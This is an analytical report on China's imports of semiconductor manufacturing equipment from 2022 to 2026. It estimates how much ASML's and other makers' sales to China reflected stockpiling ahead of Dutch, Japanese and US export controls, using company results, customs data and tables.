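The purchases were large enough to raise China's total imports from the Netherlands. These rose by 29.5% in October 2023 compared with a year earlier, while China's imports from the European Union fell by 1.3%, according to the South China Morning Post.

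### ASML's sales to China

China's share of ASML's system sales, which cover machines but not service or upgrades, rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second and 46% in the third. It then fell to 39% in the fourth quarter, according to Counterpoint Research, which put the share for the whole year at 29%. The next table converts these shares into euros, using the quarterly sales reported in ASML (2023) and ASML (2024).

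| Period in 2023 | ASML's system sales | China's share | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | €5.34 billion | 8% | €0.43 billion |
| Second quarter | €5.61 billion | 24% | €1.35 billion |
| Third quarter | €5.31 billion | 46% | €2.44 billion |
| Fourth quarter | €5.68 billion | 39% | €2.22 billion |
| Whole year | €21.94 billion | 29% | €6.36 billion |

The four quarters add up to €6.43 billion, slightly more than the figure for the year, because ASML rounds the percentages. China accounted for 26.3% of total sales including service, according to ASML's annual report, as quoted by TechPowerUp. That comes to about €7.25 billion, so ASML earned nearly €0.9 billion in China from maintaining and upgrading machines.

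ASML's sales figures and customs data agree closely for each half of 2023. At that year's average exchange rate of about $1.08 to the euro, ASML sold $1.9 billion of systems to China in the first half and $5.0 billion in the second. Customs data show $1.95 billion and $4.9–5.3 billion. By either measure, more than 70% of the year's purchases came in the second half. The two sources would probably agree less closely for single months or quarters, because fast shipments appear in ASML's accounts late. TechNode reported €2.44 billion for both Chinese customs imports and ASML's sales in the third quarter, which looks like a mix-up, although the true import figure may not have been far off.

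ASML had not expected its sales to China to rise so much. In January 2023 it forecast that they would stay at about €2.2 billion, according to Shen, who described this as 14% of annual revenue. The 14% must refer to system sales in 2022, which were €15.4 billion. ASML (2023) expected total sales to grow by more than 25%, to at least €26.5 billion, and €2.2 billion would be only about 8% of that.

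ASML's system sales to China were almost three times the forecast, a difference of about €4.2 billion. Its total sales, at €27.6 billion, were only about €1.1 billion above the minimum it had forecast. ASML had therefore probably expected to deliver most of the extra machines that went to China to customers elsewhere.

### What the rise in prices means

The average price of a Dutch machine rose from about $14 million in 2022 to nearly $30 million in 2023, according to Hsiao, who took the increase as a sign of a shift towards better DUV scanners. Hsiao suggested that Chinese suppliers might already be meeting the demand for simpler machines.

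The average price of Dutch chipmaking equipment doubled mostly because lithography machines, which cost far more than the rest, rose from 42% of the units in 2022 to 72% in 2023. For lithography machines alone, the estimates above give an average of $27–33 million in 2022 and $39–41 million in 2023, a rise of roughly 25–45%.

Chinese-made machines were less than 5% of the lithography machines in the country's chip factories in 2021, according to TechNode, so Chinese suppliers were not replacing ASML's simpler machines. China also bought more of ASML's dry scanners, the DUV models without a water layer under the lens. According to ASML sales data obtained by the House Select Committee on the CCP, China's share of the dry scanners ASML sold rose from 36% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and its share of immersion scanners rose from 26% to 45%.

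ASML sold 396 DUV machines worldwide in 2023, of which 32%, or about 127, were immersion scanners. Based on the shares above, China received about 57 of these (45%) and about 140 of the 269 dry scanners (52%). The total of 197 is higher than the 176 in the customs data, probably because ASML's count includes used machines and customs may file some of ASML's simpler machines as step-and-repeat aligners.

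Immersion scanners made up less than a third of the machines China bought from ASML in 2023, but they must have accounted for most of what it spent. China's share of the immersion scanners ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. ASML also sold more of them worldwide, so the number going to China increased by more than 70%.

ASML's other customers were also moving to more expensive DUV scanners, but more slowly. The next table divides ASML's sales by the number of machines. The number for China is based on the Select Committee's figures for China's share of all lithography machines, 29% in 2022 and 44% in 2023.

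| Average revenue per DUV machine | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | €22–23 million | €32 million | up 40–50% |
| All other customers | €26–27 million | €30 million | up just over 10% |

The calculation is rough because the published shares are rounded and ASML's sales to China include some measuring instruments, but the difference is too large for either problem to explain. In 2022 Chinese buyers chose cheaper DUV machines than ASML's other customers did, and in 2023 they chose slightly more expensive ones. Stockpiling should produce this kind of shift, although a Chinese chipmaker building a more advanced factory would also buy more immersion scanners.

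### Which models and which buyers

Average prices calculated from customs data are not enough to determine which models Chinese companies bought. The 21 Dutch machines that arrived in October 2023 cost $32 million each on average, and the 16 that arrived in November cost $48 million. TechNode took the increase as a sign that Chinese companies were still acquiring more advanced machines. If a dry scanner costs $15 million and an immersion scanner $80 million, the November total of $762.7 million would correspond to about 8 of each. If the immersion scanners were older models at $60 million each, it would correspond to about 12 immersion scanners and 4 dry ones. The first mix contains fewer immersion scanners but could include more of the restricted models.

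The Select Committee confirms that China bought all three restricted models, the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. In January 2024, ASML expected export restrictions to reduce its sales in China by 10–15% that year, according to TechNode's *ASML forecasts 10-15% sales drop in Chinese market this year* (2024).

Based on the 2023 figure of €6.36 billion, the forecast loss is €0.6–1.0 billion, or about 7–12 scanners at the €80–90 million price of the newest models. China may have bought more restricted scanners than this in 2023, because ASML may have expected some customers to buy the NXT:1980i instead, which would reduce the lost sales. It may also have bought fewer, because the forecast included older immersion scanners that certain advanced factories could no longer get. The restricted models were probably a minority of the 57 or so immersion scanners, but the evidence is indirect.

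Even less is known about the buyers, because customs data do not distinguish a scanner for SMIC from one for a foreign-owned factory in China. TrendForce reported that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said the vast majority of the company's Chinese customers made chips at 28 nanometres and above. That may well be true by number of customers, but a few advanced chipmakers could still have bought a large share of the best machines.

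The Select Committee found that ASML's 30 largest customers in China between 2022 and 2024 included SMIC's Beijing company, YMTC, which is China's largest maker of flash memory chips, and three chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei (SwaySure, PST and SiEn). The list is based on total purchases over the three years, so it does not show how many immersion scanners each company received in 2023, or whether it installed or stored them.

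### Arrivals in early 2024

Any restricted scanners that arrived in January 2024 must have left the Netherlands shortly before the temporary licences ran out, so there were probably few of them. The delay could be longer in ASML's accounts, because the company counts the sale of a scanner sent as a fast shipment only once the customer has accepted the machine. Its Chinese sales in early 2024 may therefore include restricted scanners that arrived in December 2023.

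With older immersion scanners still available to most Chinese factories, China's share of the immersion scanners ASML sold rose again in 2024, to 70%.

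## Etching, deposition and total equipment imports

China spent 34% more on foreign deposition machines and 12% more on foreign etching machines in 2023 than in 2022, while its spending on foreign lithography machines more than doubled. Chinese buyers had almost four months' warning of Japan's controls on some deposition and etching machines, but the evidence that they stockpiled these machines is much weaker than the evidence that they stockpiled Dutch lithography scanners.

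### Imports by type of machine

Chinese customs officials classify machines that turn wafers into chips under ten tariff lines. The next table, calculated from Hsiao's figures for these lines, combines the two for lithography. Chemical vapour deposition forms a film from gases that react on the wafer, while physical vapour deposition moves atoms onto it from a solid source. Plasma etching removes material with an electrically charged gas.

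| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | Change | Share of total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | $3.96 billion | $8.75 billion | +121% | 55% |
| Chemical vapour deposition | $3.72 billion | $4.88 billion | +31% | 13% |
| Physical vapour deposition | $1.10 billion | $1.41 billion | +28% | 3% |
| Other deposition | $0.25 billion | $0.52 billion | +106% | 3% |
| Plasma etching | $3.75 billion | $4.40 billion | +17% | 7% |
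| Other etching and stripping | $0.87 billion | $0.79 billion | −10% | −1% |
| Ion implanters | $1.06 billion | $1.33 billion | +25% | 3% |
| Heat treatment | $1.74 billion | $1.81 billion | +4% | 1% |
| Other machines | $2.24 billion | $3.52 billion | +57% | 15% |
| All ten lines | $18.71 billion | $27.40 billion | +46% | 100% |

The "other machines" probably include photoresist coaters. In mid-2023, Tokyo Electron's coater sales grew faster than the company had planned, according to an earnings call in Alpha Spread's *Tokyo Electron Ltd*. A new scanner normally needs a coater next to it, so scanner purchases may explain part of this increase.

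China imported 8% fewer plasma etching machines in 2023 than in 2022, but paid 27% more for each one on average. The number of chemical vapour deposition machines it imported rose by only 7%. The growth in spending therefore overstates how many extra machines Chinese companies could have stockpiled. They may have been buying better machines abroad and simpler ones at home.

These counts may be misleading. The number of imported ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon, fell from 2,425 in 2022 to 425, while their total value rose. The 2022 figure presumably includes many cheap devices that importers declared under the same line.

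The ten lines leave out parts and most inspection equipment. Silverado's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* includes both, and China spent roughly $4 billion on each in 2023. On this wider measure, total imports fell from $38.6 billion in 2021 to $35.0 billion in 2022, then rose to $42.5 billion in 2023. Nearly half of the 2023 increase made up for the 2022 fall.

Subtracting the ten lines from Silverado's totals leaves about $16.3 billion in 2022 and $15.1 billion in 2023. Imports of everything else fell slightly, but they would probably have risen if companies had been stockpiling every kind of equipment. The remainder also includes machines for making blank wafers and some solar equipment, so companies could still have bought more spare parts for chip factories.

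### Why published totals differ

Estimates of how much chipmaking equipment China bought in 2023 range from $27 billion to $43 billion. Bloomberg's figure comes from TrendForce's *China's Chip Equipment Imports Surge 14% to Nearly USD 40 Billion* (2024), and the industry sales figure comes from the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan (SEAJ, 2024).

| Source | 2022 | 2023 | Growth | What it counts |
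|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiao | $18.7 billion | $27.4 billion | 46% | Imports under the ten lines for machines that make chips on wafers |
| SEAJ | $28.3 billion | $36.6 billion | 29% | Manufacturers' billings to customers in China |
| Bloomberg | about $35 billion | nearly $40 billion | 14% | Customs data for a wider group of equipment |
| Silverado | $35.0 billion | $42.5 billion | 21% | The ten lines, plus wafer-making machines, parts, inspection and testing equipment, and some other machinery |

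Hsiao's total grew fastest because lithography makes up a larger part of it. Imports set a record in 2023 in Silverado's data but were only the second highest since 2015 in Bloomberg's, probably because the two counted different tariff lines. Hsiao's narrow total is the most useful for studying the controls, which applied mainly to complete machines.

All of the growth in 2023 came in the second half of the year. In Silverado's data, first-half imports were lower than a year earlier. Imports in June and July totaled $5 billion, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools*.

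In the third quarter, equipment imports rose 93% from a year earlier to 63.4 billion yuan ($8.7 billion), according to a Nikkei analysis summarised by JW Insights. The Netherlands supplied 30% of the total, Japan 25% and the United States 9%. These shares and Nikkei's growth rates for each country imply that Dutch machines accounted for at least half of the increase, Japanese machines for about 15% and machines shipped from the United States for about 3%. Most of the remaining 30% or so of the increase must have come from other Asian countries.

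The growth rates for the end of 2023 are high partly because imports had been weak a year earlier. China imported $4.3 billion of equipment in October 2023, up from $2.4 billion in October 2022 (Cao, *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders*). The US rule took effect in October 2022. Tokyo Electron's finance manager, Hiroshi Kawamoto, said equipment demand dipped in late 2022 because American companies could not ship to Chinese customers (Taipei Times, 2023).

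Manufacturers could supply China because their other customers were buying less. In SEAJ's data, equipment sales outside China fell by 12% in 2023, including a 27% fall in Taiwan, and world sales hardly changed. Chinese buyers therefore did not have to outbid other customers for most types of machine.

### Imports from Japan before and after July 2023

China imported $7.5 billion of Japanese chipmaking machines in 2023, up 28% from 2022. Hsiao found that these imports grew fastest in July, when Japan's controls took effect, and in December. The July increase is consistent with buyers rushing to beat the deadline. But by December the Japanese controls had been in force for more than four months, and the next deadline was the expiry of the temporary Dutch licences.

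Monthly figures from DIGITIMES add up to $2.98 billion for the first half of 2023, only about 2% more than a year earlier. Subtracting this from Hsiao's annual figure leaves $4.54 billion for the second half, an increase of roughly 53%. Nearly all of the year's growth therefore came in the second half, when the controls took effect. From April to June, after the announcement, imports were about 17% higher than a year earlier, although they fell by 9% in May.

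Japan's total exports of chipmaking machinery fell sharply in August 2023. Weak demand in Taiwan explains the fall better than the new controls, which Kishikawa (2023) blamed in *August 2023 Trade Statistics*. Equipment sales in Taiwan fell by 34% from the second quarter to the third, while sales in China rose by 46%, according to SEAJ figures reported by TrendForce (2023).

Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi made the most careful study of the Japanese rule, *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, using monthly Japanese exports to 151 countries from January 2021 to December 2023. They compared exports of chipmaking equipment to China with exports to the 42 countries that kept the simpler licensing procedure, and used similar unrestricted machinery to adjust for other changes in trade. Exports to China rose relative to exports to the comparison countries after the announcement,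 and rose even more once the rule took effect.

The first increase could reflect stockpiling, but the second is harder to explain that way, since the listed machines now needed individual licences. Exports to the comparison countries were falling, mainly because of Taiwan. That decline would make exports to China look stronger by comparison even if Chinese companies had not changed their plans.

### Which listed machines China bought

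Public trade data cannot show which of Japan's 23 listed items Chinese companies bought. Japan's export statistics put all chipmaking machines under a single code. China's ten tariff lines are more detailed, but each combines listed and unlisted machines. For example, a listed machine that deposits ruthenium film shares a line with ordinary deposition machines.

China also had little use for some of the listed items. Three of the four lithography items are for use with EUV scanners, which China does not have. The machines that deposit films for EUV masks and those that inspect the masks are also for use with these scanners. A Chinese company might have wanted one of these items for research, but was unlikely to want one for a factory.

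The fourth lithography item is the immersion scanner, which Nikon makes. Using Chinese import data, Hayakawa and colleagues found that after the announcement, China imported more from Japan in the category that probably includes these scanners. This is the best evidence that Chinese companies stockpiled a listed Japanese machine, although the category also includes older scanners that Japan did not restrict.

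The three economists found no comparable increase in imports of deposition or etching machines, although these account for 14 of the 23 listed items. After the rule took effect, imports of Japanese physical vapour deposition machines fell, while imports of step-and-repeat aligners and of the "other machines" rose. The economists suggest that the aligners were older, unrestricted models that China may have used to make power chips for electric cars. A small rush to buy a few listed deposition machines could have gone unnoticed because the import categories are so broad.

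### Japanese companies' sales to China

Tokyo Electron's sales to China rose in every quarter from the start of 2023 to March 2024. In the next table, the figures up to June 2023 come from DIGITIMES, and the next two come from Tokyo Electron's earnings calls. The last figure is an estimate based on the annual results in AllMind's *TOELY Q4 2024 Earnings Call*.

| Quarter | Total sales | Sales to China | China's share |
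|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022 | ¥474 billion | ¥102 billion | 22% |
| July–September 2022 | ¥709 billion | ¥181 billion | 26% |
| October–December 2022 | ¥468 billion | ¥107 billion | 23% |
| January–March 2023 | ¥558 billion | ¥137 billion | 25% |
| April–June 2023 | ¥392 billion | ¥154 billion | 39% |
| July–September 2023 | ¥428 billion | ¥183 billion | 43% |
| October–December 2023 | ¥464 billion | ¥217 billion | 47% |
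| January–March 2024 | ¥547 billion | about ¥255 billion | about 47% |

China's share of sales exaggerates the increase in its purchases. The share rose from 26% to 43% between the third quarters of 2022 and 2023 because sales to everyone else fell by more than half, while the amount China spent stayed almost the same.

In the financial year to March 2024, sales to China rose by more than 50%. Other Japanese companies had similar results. China's share of sales at Screen Holdings, which makes wafer-cleaning machines, rose from 19% to 43% that year, according to Newsio's *Japanese chip equipment firms count on China sales* (2024).

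Tokyo Electron's sales to China kept rising after Japan's controls took effect in July 2023. They should have fallen if Chinese companies had mainly been stockpiling its listed machines. Kawamoto said in August that Chinese customers knew about the restrictions and had changed their plans, and that the controls had not reduced sales. Most of the demand was for mature-chip equipment, which Japan had largely left unrestricted. *Japan's chipmaking companies can't quit the China chip market* (Lim, 2023) also reported strong Chinese interest in older machines.

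In February 2024, Tokyo Electron raised its estimate of the world equipment market in 2023 to about $95 billion because Chinese customers had brought investment forward, according to a later call published by Alpha Spread. However, the company had also gained 20 to 30 new customers in China, and its chief executive, Toshiki Kawai, had said in August that the demand was "not just a passing trend", according to JW Insights. A new company equipping its first factory may well buy early, but it still needs most of the machines.

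### American machines from Singapore and Malaysia

Chipmaking equipment is often shipped from a country other than the one where its manufacturer is based. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA all have large factories in Singapore, according to Apricitas' *The US-China Chip War is Escalating*. Subsidiaries of foreign equipment companies also build machines in Malaysia, South Korea and Israel, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

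Singapore was China's largest supplier of chemical vapour deposition machines in 2023, while Malaysia and Japan were the largest suppliers of plasma etching machines. On Silverado's wider measure, China imported $6.9 billion of equipment from Singapore and $2.0 billion from Malaysia, compared with $5.9 billion from the United States. Direct shipments from the United States therefore greatly understate American companies' sales.

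Chinese imports of complete machines from the United States fell by 4% in 2023, according to Hsiao. Yet around the end of the year, China accounted for 45% of revenue at Applied Materials, up from 17% a year earlier. Its share rose from 24% to 40% at Lam Research and from 23% to 41% at KLA over the same period. These shares rose partly because other customers were spending less, as at Tokyo Electron, but the companies were clearly still selling large amounts of equipment to China.

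Exports through third countries further complicate the trade data. Singapore reported $9.0 billion of equipment exports to China, about $2 billion more than China recorded as imports from Singapore. According to Silverado, some of these goods were re-exports, which Chinese officials may have recorded under the country that made them. By contrast, China recorded $2.0 billion of imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.7 billion of exports to China.

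### Why lithography was different

Chinese companies had less reason to stockpile etching and deposition machines than scanners because substitutes were easier to find. Several foreign suppliers compete for the same orders, and Chinese equipment makers were improving, mainly outside lithography. The Chinese makers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, according to the Select Committee.

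There is little evidence that Chinese buyers who lost access to American machines without notice in October 2022 switched to Japanese suppliers on a large scale. Hayakawa and colleagues found that Japanese exports to China rose after the US rule, but the effect disappeared when they adjusted for seasonal patterns.

China's spending on imported equipment shifted toward lithography in 2023, which strengthens the case that it stockpiled scanners. In 2022, China spent about $2.40 on imported etching and deposition machines for every dollar it spent on lithography. In 2023, it spent less than $1.40. New factories need all three types of machine, so an ordinary expansion should have increased spending on them more evenly.

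Part of this change has other causes. Chinese-made machines were replacing some imported etching and deposition machines, but not imported scanners. Tokyo Electron's managers also said in November 2023 that scanner manufacturers were catching up on deliveries that shortages had delayed the year before. Some of the scanners that arrived in 2023 may therefore have gone to factories that already had the other machines.

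## How much of the buying the coming controls caused

ASML sold €6.4 billion of machines to China in 2023, nearly three times what it had forecast that January. Many observers attributed this to the coming controls. The Taipei Times reported in October 2023 that Chinese chipmakers had increased their orders to buy before the controls took effect, and Sander Tordoir of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, told the South China Morning Post that China was on a buying spree.

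ASML said it was mostly filling old Chinese orders, because other customers had postponed theirs. China was also using state money to expand its production of mature chips, and would have needed more machines for that even without the coming controls. Its chipmakers may have feared that later controls would go further, and stockpiled machines that no government had yet restricted.

These explanations overlap. A company may have placed an old order because it already feared controls, and a state that pays for new factories can also pay for machines to keep in reserve.

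### Old orders and postponed deliveries

In 2021 and 2022 ASML had more orders than it could fill, and its Chinese customers waited longer than most. ASML (2023) told investors in October 2023 that "the majority of the orders" for that year's shipments to China "were booked in 2022". In an interview transcribed in Alpha Spread's *ASML Holding NV*, its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said most of that quarter's shipments came from orders placed in 2022 "and even the year before". ASML said it had filled "significantly less than 50%" of Chinese demand over the previous two years.

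ASML (2023) said on its April call that demand for DUV machines in 2022 was 50% higher than the number it could build. The gap shrank to 30% by the end of the year and 20% by the end of March 2023, because other customers, especially makers of memory chips, were postponing deliveries in a weak market. In Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*, Peter Wennink, the chief executive, had taken comfort in this gap as a "buffer" against export controls, since ASML could presumably sell elsewhere whatever it could not send to China. In 2023, ASML instead redirected machines to China. "Anything that doesn't ship to any other country goes to China," Wennink said on the July call of ASML (2023), adding that some Chinese orders would still have to wait until 2024.

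ASML's figures are consistent with this account. In January 2023, Chinese orders made up about 15% of its €40 billion backlog, or about €6.0 billion, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch lithography gear giant ASML expects steady China sales in 2023* (2023). ASML had delivered €4.3 billion of machines to China over the previous two years. If all the outstanding orders dated from those years, Chinese companies had received 42% of the €10.3 billion they had ordered. The outstanding orders were enough to cover nearly everything ASML sold to China in 2023.

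But an early order can still be stockpiling, depending on when it was placed. In January 2024, Dassen said that customers had placed many of the orders by the end of 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024), but TrendForce reported that he meant orders received *at* the end of 2022. If the orders were spread over two years, most of them came before the US rule of 7 October 2022. If they arrived in the last weeks of 2022, the buyers already knew about that rule and had good reason to expect a Dutch one.

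Chinese companies may also have needed less than a low fill rate suggests, because a customer who expects to receive half of an order has an incentive to order twice as much.

ASML's account also does not explain why Chinese companies did not postpone deliveries when other customers did. An analyst on the July call pointed out that Chinese logic factories were running at least as far below capacity as factories elsewhere, and Wennink agreed that current demand was weak. Having paid in advance gave Chinese customers some reason to take the machines, but they must also have wanted them for something other than that year's chip sales.

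Chinese customers were also still placing new orders. At the end of March 2023, they accounted for more than 20% of ASML's €39 billion backlog, or at least €7.8 billion, even though ASML had delivered €0.4 billion of machines to China since January. This implies at least €2.2 billion of new Chinese orders in three months, more than half of all orders ASML received. By the same method, Chinese orders in the first half of the year totaled at least €3.4 billion, or about 40% of all orders.

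The estimate is rough, because each percentage point of the backlog is worth about €0.4 billion, but it suggests that Chinese companies ordered heavily after the January reports and the March announcement, while ASML's other customers held back. Wennink put lead times at 12 to 18 months, so most of these machines cannot have arrived before 2024. Part of the response to the Dutch announcement would therefore not appear in the 2023 sales figures.

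### State money and new factories

Wennink told the analyst that China was making a "strategic investment". Chinese manufacturers of electric cars, power equipment and industrial machinery needed mature chips and no longer wanted to depend on foreign suppliers as political tensions rose. He had said in April that one carmaker's plans alone would require several new factories making 28- and 45-nanometre chips.

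By the definition used here, equipping such a factory is not stockpiling, because the machines go straight into production. But fear of export controls may still be one reason for building it. Here the buyers feared losing access to foreign chips, not to scanners as a stockpiler would.

The American rule of 2022 also changed what Chinese companies built. Wennink said in January 2023 that it had first led them to invest in capacity for slightly less advanced chips. By April, he said, almost all the Chinese customers he knew had dropped plans the rule might cover and were ordering the NXT:1980i instead of the NXT:2050i or NXT:2100i. ASML had by then stopped making the NXT:2000i, so the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i were the only restricted models still in production.

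China's policy of making its own chips is much older than the equipment controls. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces it to a 2006 science plan and to a 2015 roadmap with targets for domestic chipmaking equipment. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of what the five leading equipment makers earned in China in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee puts the three rounds of China's main state chip fund at about $100 billion.

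This money makes a long expansion plausible, but it also makes stockpiling cheaper, so it is little help in deciding between the two.

### Three baselines for 2023

The amount that Chinese companies bought because they expected controls can be estimated as:

excess purchases = sum of (actual purchases − baseline) over the period

The baseline is what China would have bought if it had expected no further controls. Nobody can observe this, so any estimate of how much buying the coming controls caused depends on the baseline assumed.

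The simplest assumption is that, without the coming controls, ASML's sales to China would have stayed at their 2022 level of €2.16 billion, or €0.54 billion a quarter. Actual sales were €0.1 billion below that quarterly level in the first quarter of 2023, then €0.8 billion, €1.9 billion and €1.7 billion above it in the next three. The differences add up to €4.3 billion, or €4.2 billion using the annual figures, which are less affected by rounding.

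| Baseline for 2023 | Value | Excess | Excess as a share of 2023 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in 2022 | €2.16 billion | €4.2 billion | 66% |
| ASML's forecast of January 2023 | about €2.2 billion | €4.2 billion | 65% |
| Deliveries from backlog, if they made up just half of 2023 sales | €3.2 billion | €3.2 billion | 50% |
| Deliveries from backlog, if ASML delivered every Chinese order outstanding at the end of 2022 | €6.0 billion | €0.4 billion | 6% |

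The first two results agree only because Wennink forecast that sales to China would be "about the same" as in 2022. ASML kept to this forecast in February, after reports of the three governments' agreement, according to Kitco's *Curbs imposed by the Dutch government under pressure* (2023). Both baselines are too low, because ASML's limited production had held down Chinese sales in 2022, and China would have received more machines once other customers postponed their deliveries, even if nobody had expected export controls.

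The backlog gives a wide range because ASML said only that a "majority" of the orders came from 2022. The lower value is based on barely more than half. The higher value is too high for a baseline because it counts every order from before 2023 as unaffected by fear of controls. Nobody outside ASML and its customers knows what share of those orders such fear prompted. If it was a quarter of the €6.0 billion, the baseline falls to €4.5 billion and the excess rises to €1.9 billion. If it was half, the excess is €3.4 billion.

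In April 2023, ASML said that Chinese customers would account for more than 20% of its system sales that year. That is about €4 billion, almost double the January forecast, and leaves an excess of about €2.3 billion. The April forecast is more realistic because it took account of the other customers' delays, but it came six weeks after the Dutch announcement, so it may already include some stockpiling.

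Export controls seem most likely to have added €2–3 billion to ASML's sales to China in 2023, or roughly a third to a half of the total. This includes machines that companies ordered in late 2022 because of the American rule and any that ASML delivered sooner because of the Dutch one. The figure could be much smaller if most of the old orders date from before October 2022.

### Did purchases follow the expected pattern?

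If the coming controls were the main reason for the purchases, deliveries should have risen before the cutoff and fallen after it. Purchases of the models about to be restricted should also have risen more than purchases of unrestricted machines.

Deliveries rose before the cutoff, with more than 70% of China's 2023 purchases from ASML arriving in the second half of the year. Other customers' postponements also freed up the most machines in that period, so ASML's account explains the timing as well as stockpiling does.

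The models Chinese buyers chose give mixed evidence on whether the coming controls caused the buying. Chinese buyers moved to more expensive DUV machines much faster than ASML's other customers did, but many of these were older immersion scanners that the Dutch rule did not cover. In October 2023, an analyst asked ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, what share of that year's shipments to China would come under the restrictions from January 2024, and he said 10–15%. That figure apparently included older immersion scanners for a handful of advanced factories covered by the new American rule.

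If Wennink's percentages referred to the value of shipments, they imply 7–12 restricted scanners, the same number implied by ASML's January 2024 sales forecast. If they referred to the number of machines, they imply 20–30 restricted scanners, worth perhaps €1.6–2.7 billion. The forecast applied the same percentages to sales, which suggests that 7–12 is the right range.

Data from the Select Committee point to the higher figure. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. If ASML sold about as many immersion scanners worldwide in 2024 as the 127 it sold in 2023, China's 70% share would be about 89, nearly all of them NXT:1980i. If this was almost three times the 2023 number, China bought a little over 30 of that model in 2023, which leaves about 25 of its 57 immersion scanners that year for the restricted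 models. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that orders and deliveries moved together.

Even if China spent €2.7 billion on restricted scanners in 2023, that would be less than half of its spending on ASML's machines that year. Most of the money went on machines that most Chinese factories could still buy in 2024. The Dutch cutoff gave those factories no direct reason to buy these machines early, although fear of a stricter cutoff might have.

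China's purchases of unrestricted machines also rose a great deal, though by less than its purchases of restricted ones. It bought a much larger share of ASML's dry scanners than in 2022, although no government had announced controls on them. New factories or deliveries that other customers had postponed explain this increase better than the Dutch rule does. China's spending on foreign lithography scanners grew several times as fast as its spending on foreign etching machines, which is clearer evidence of stockpiling.

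### Purchases from 2024 to 2026

China's purchases of chipmaking equipment rose in 2024, although they had been expected to fall. In the first quarter, just after the temporary Dutch licences ran out, China accounted for a record 49% of ASML's system sales, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chip equipment giant ASML misses orders forecast*. China's total equipment imports for the year reached a record $49.2 billion, about a sixth more than in 2023, according to Silverado's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*.

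| Year | China's equipment imports | Five leading makers' revenue from China | China's share of ASML's sales | ASML's sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $35.0 billion | about $23 billion | 14% (machines only) | €2.2 billion (machines only) |
| 2023 | $42.5 billion | – | 26% | €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | $49.2 billion | $38 billion | 36% | about €10 billion |
| 2025 | – | – | 24%, 27% and 42% in the first three quarters | – |
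| 2026 | – | – | about 20% (forecast) | about €8.9 billion (forecast) |

ASML's figures include service except where marked in the table, though some of the quarterly shares for 2025 probably cover only machines. The euro amount for 2024 is based on ASML's prediction that total sales would be close to the €27.6 billion of 2023.

The five leading makers' revenue from China was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2022. China's share of their total revenue rose from about 25% to 39% over the same period, which implies that their sales elsewhere fell by more than a tenth. The weak demand outside China that had let ASML supply Chinese buyers in 2023 therefore seems to have lasted into 2024 across the industry.

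ASML expected a decline in 2025, and its new chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had forecast that China would account for slightly more than 25% of system sales that year, according to the Select Committee. China's share was close to this in the first two quarters but jumped to 42% in the third. Dassen described a "very high cycle in China" over the previous couple of years and expected more normal business in 2026, the Taipei Times reported. Fouquet predicted that sales to China would "decline significantly" in 2026 from their 2024 and 2025 level, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025).

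Since 2024, Chinese purchases from ASML have fallen much more as a share of the company's sales than in euros. In October 2026, ASML expected China to account for about 20% of its sales that year, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). The company forecast total sales of €44–45 billion, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026). China would therefore spend €8.8–9.0 billion, about a tenth less than in 2024 and over a fifth more than in 2023. Its share fell mainly because ASML's other business grew quickly. ASML expected revenue from EUV scanners, which Chinese companies cannot buy, to rise by more than 45% in 2026.

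Machines that Chinese buyers ordered in early 2023 would have started to arrive in early 2024, so a long delay between order and delivery could explain why sales stayed high then, but not why they were still high in 2026.

### What the continued buying implies

Companies that stockpile buy equipment early, so their purchases will later fall unless they keep buying further and further ahead. With each year of high purchases, it becomes harder to believe that they are still buying ahead.

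For equipment as a whole, stockpiling could still account for the entire increase up to the end of 2024. China's imports exceeded their 2022 level by $7.5 billion in 2023 and $14.2 billion in 2024, or $21.7 billion in total. This is about seven months of imports at the 2022 rate, and a cautious industry with state funding might well hold that much in reserve. If imports then fell to 20% below the 2022 level, the reserve would cover the shortfall for about three years.

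ASML's sales are much harder to explain as stockpiling, because in 2026 they were still above their 2023 level. Fouquet said in October 2026 that China was still building factories and that this would support demand in 2027 and beyond. CSIS found that the three largest American makers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. That growth began well before the 2022 controls, which suggests a lasting expansion.

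The growth in China's chip exports adds little evidence that the machines are in use, because nearly all of it came from higher prices or more valuable products. The value of exports doubled to $257 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to customs figures cited by Zhang, but the average value of each exported chip rose by 96%, so the number of chips rose by only about 4%.

There is also evidence that Chinese companies stockpiled against later and wider controls. CSIS considers this the most likely explanation for the high sales, partly because the US government had said it would update its rules every year. In July 2024, the chief executives of ASML and the deposition-equipment maker ASM predicted that Chinese chipmakers would soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" their earlier purchases. A month later, a Lam Research executive spoke of "inventory stocking".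 CSIS infers that many machines had not yet been installed. This may be right, but chipmakers can also have trouble digesting machines that are installed but don't yet have enough work.

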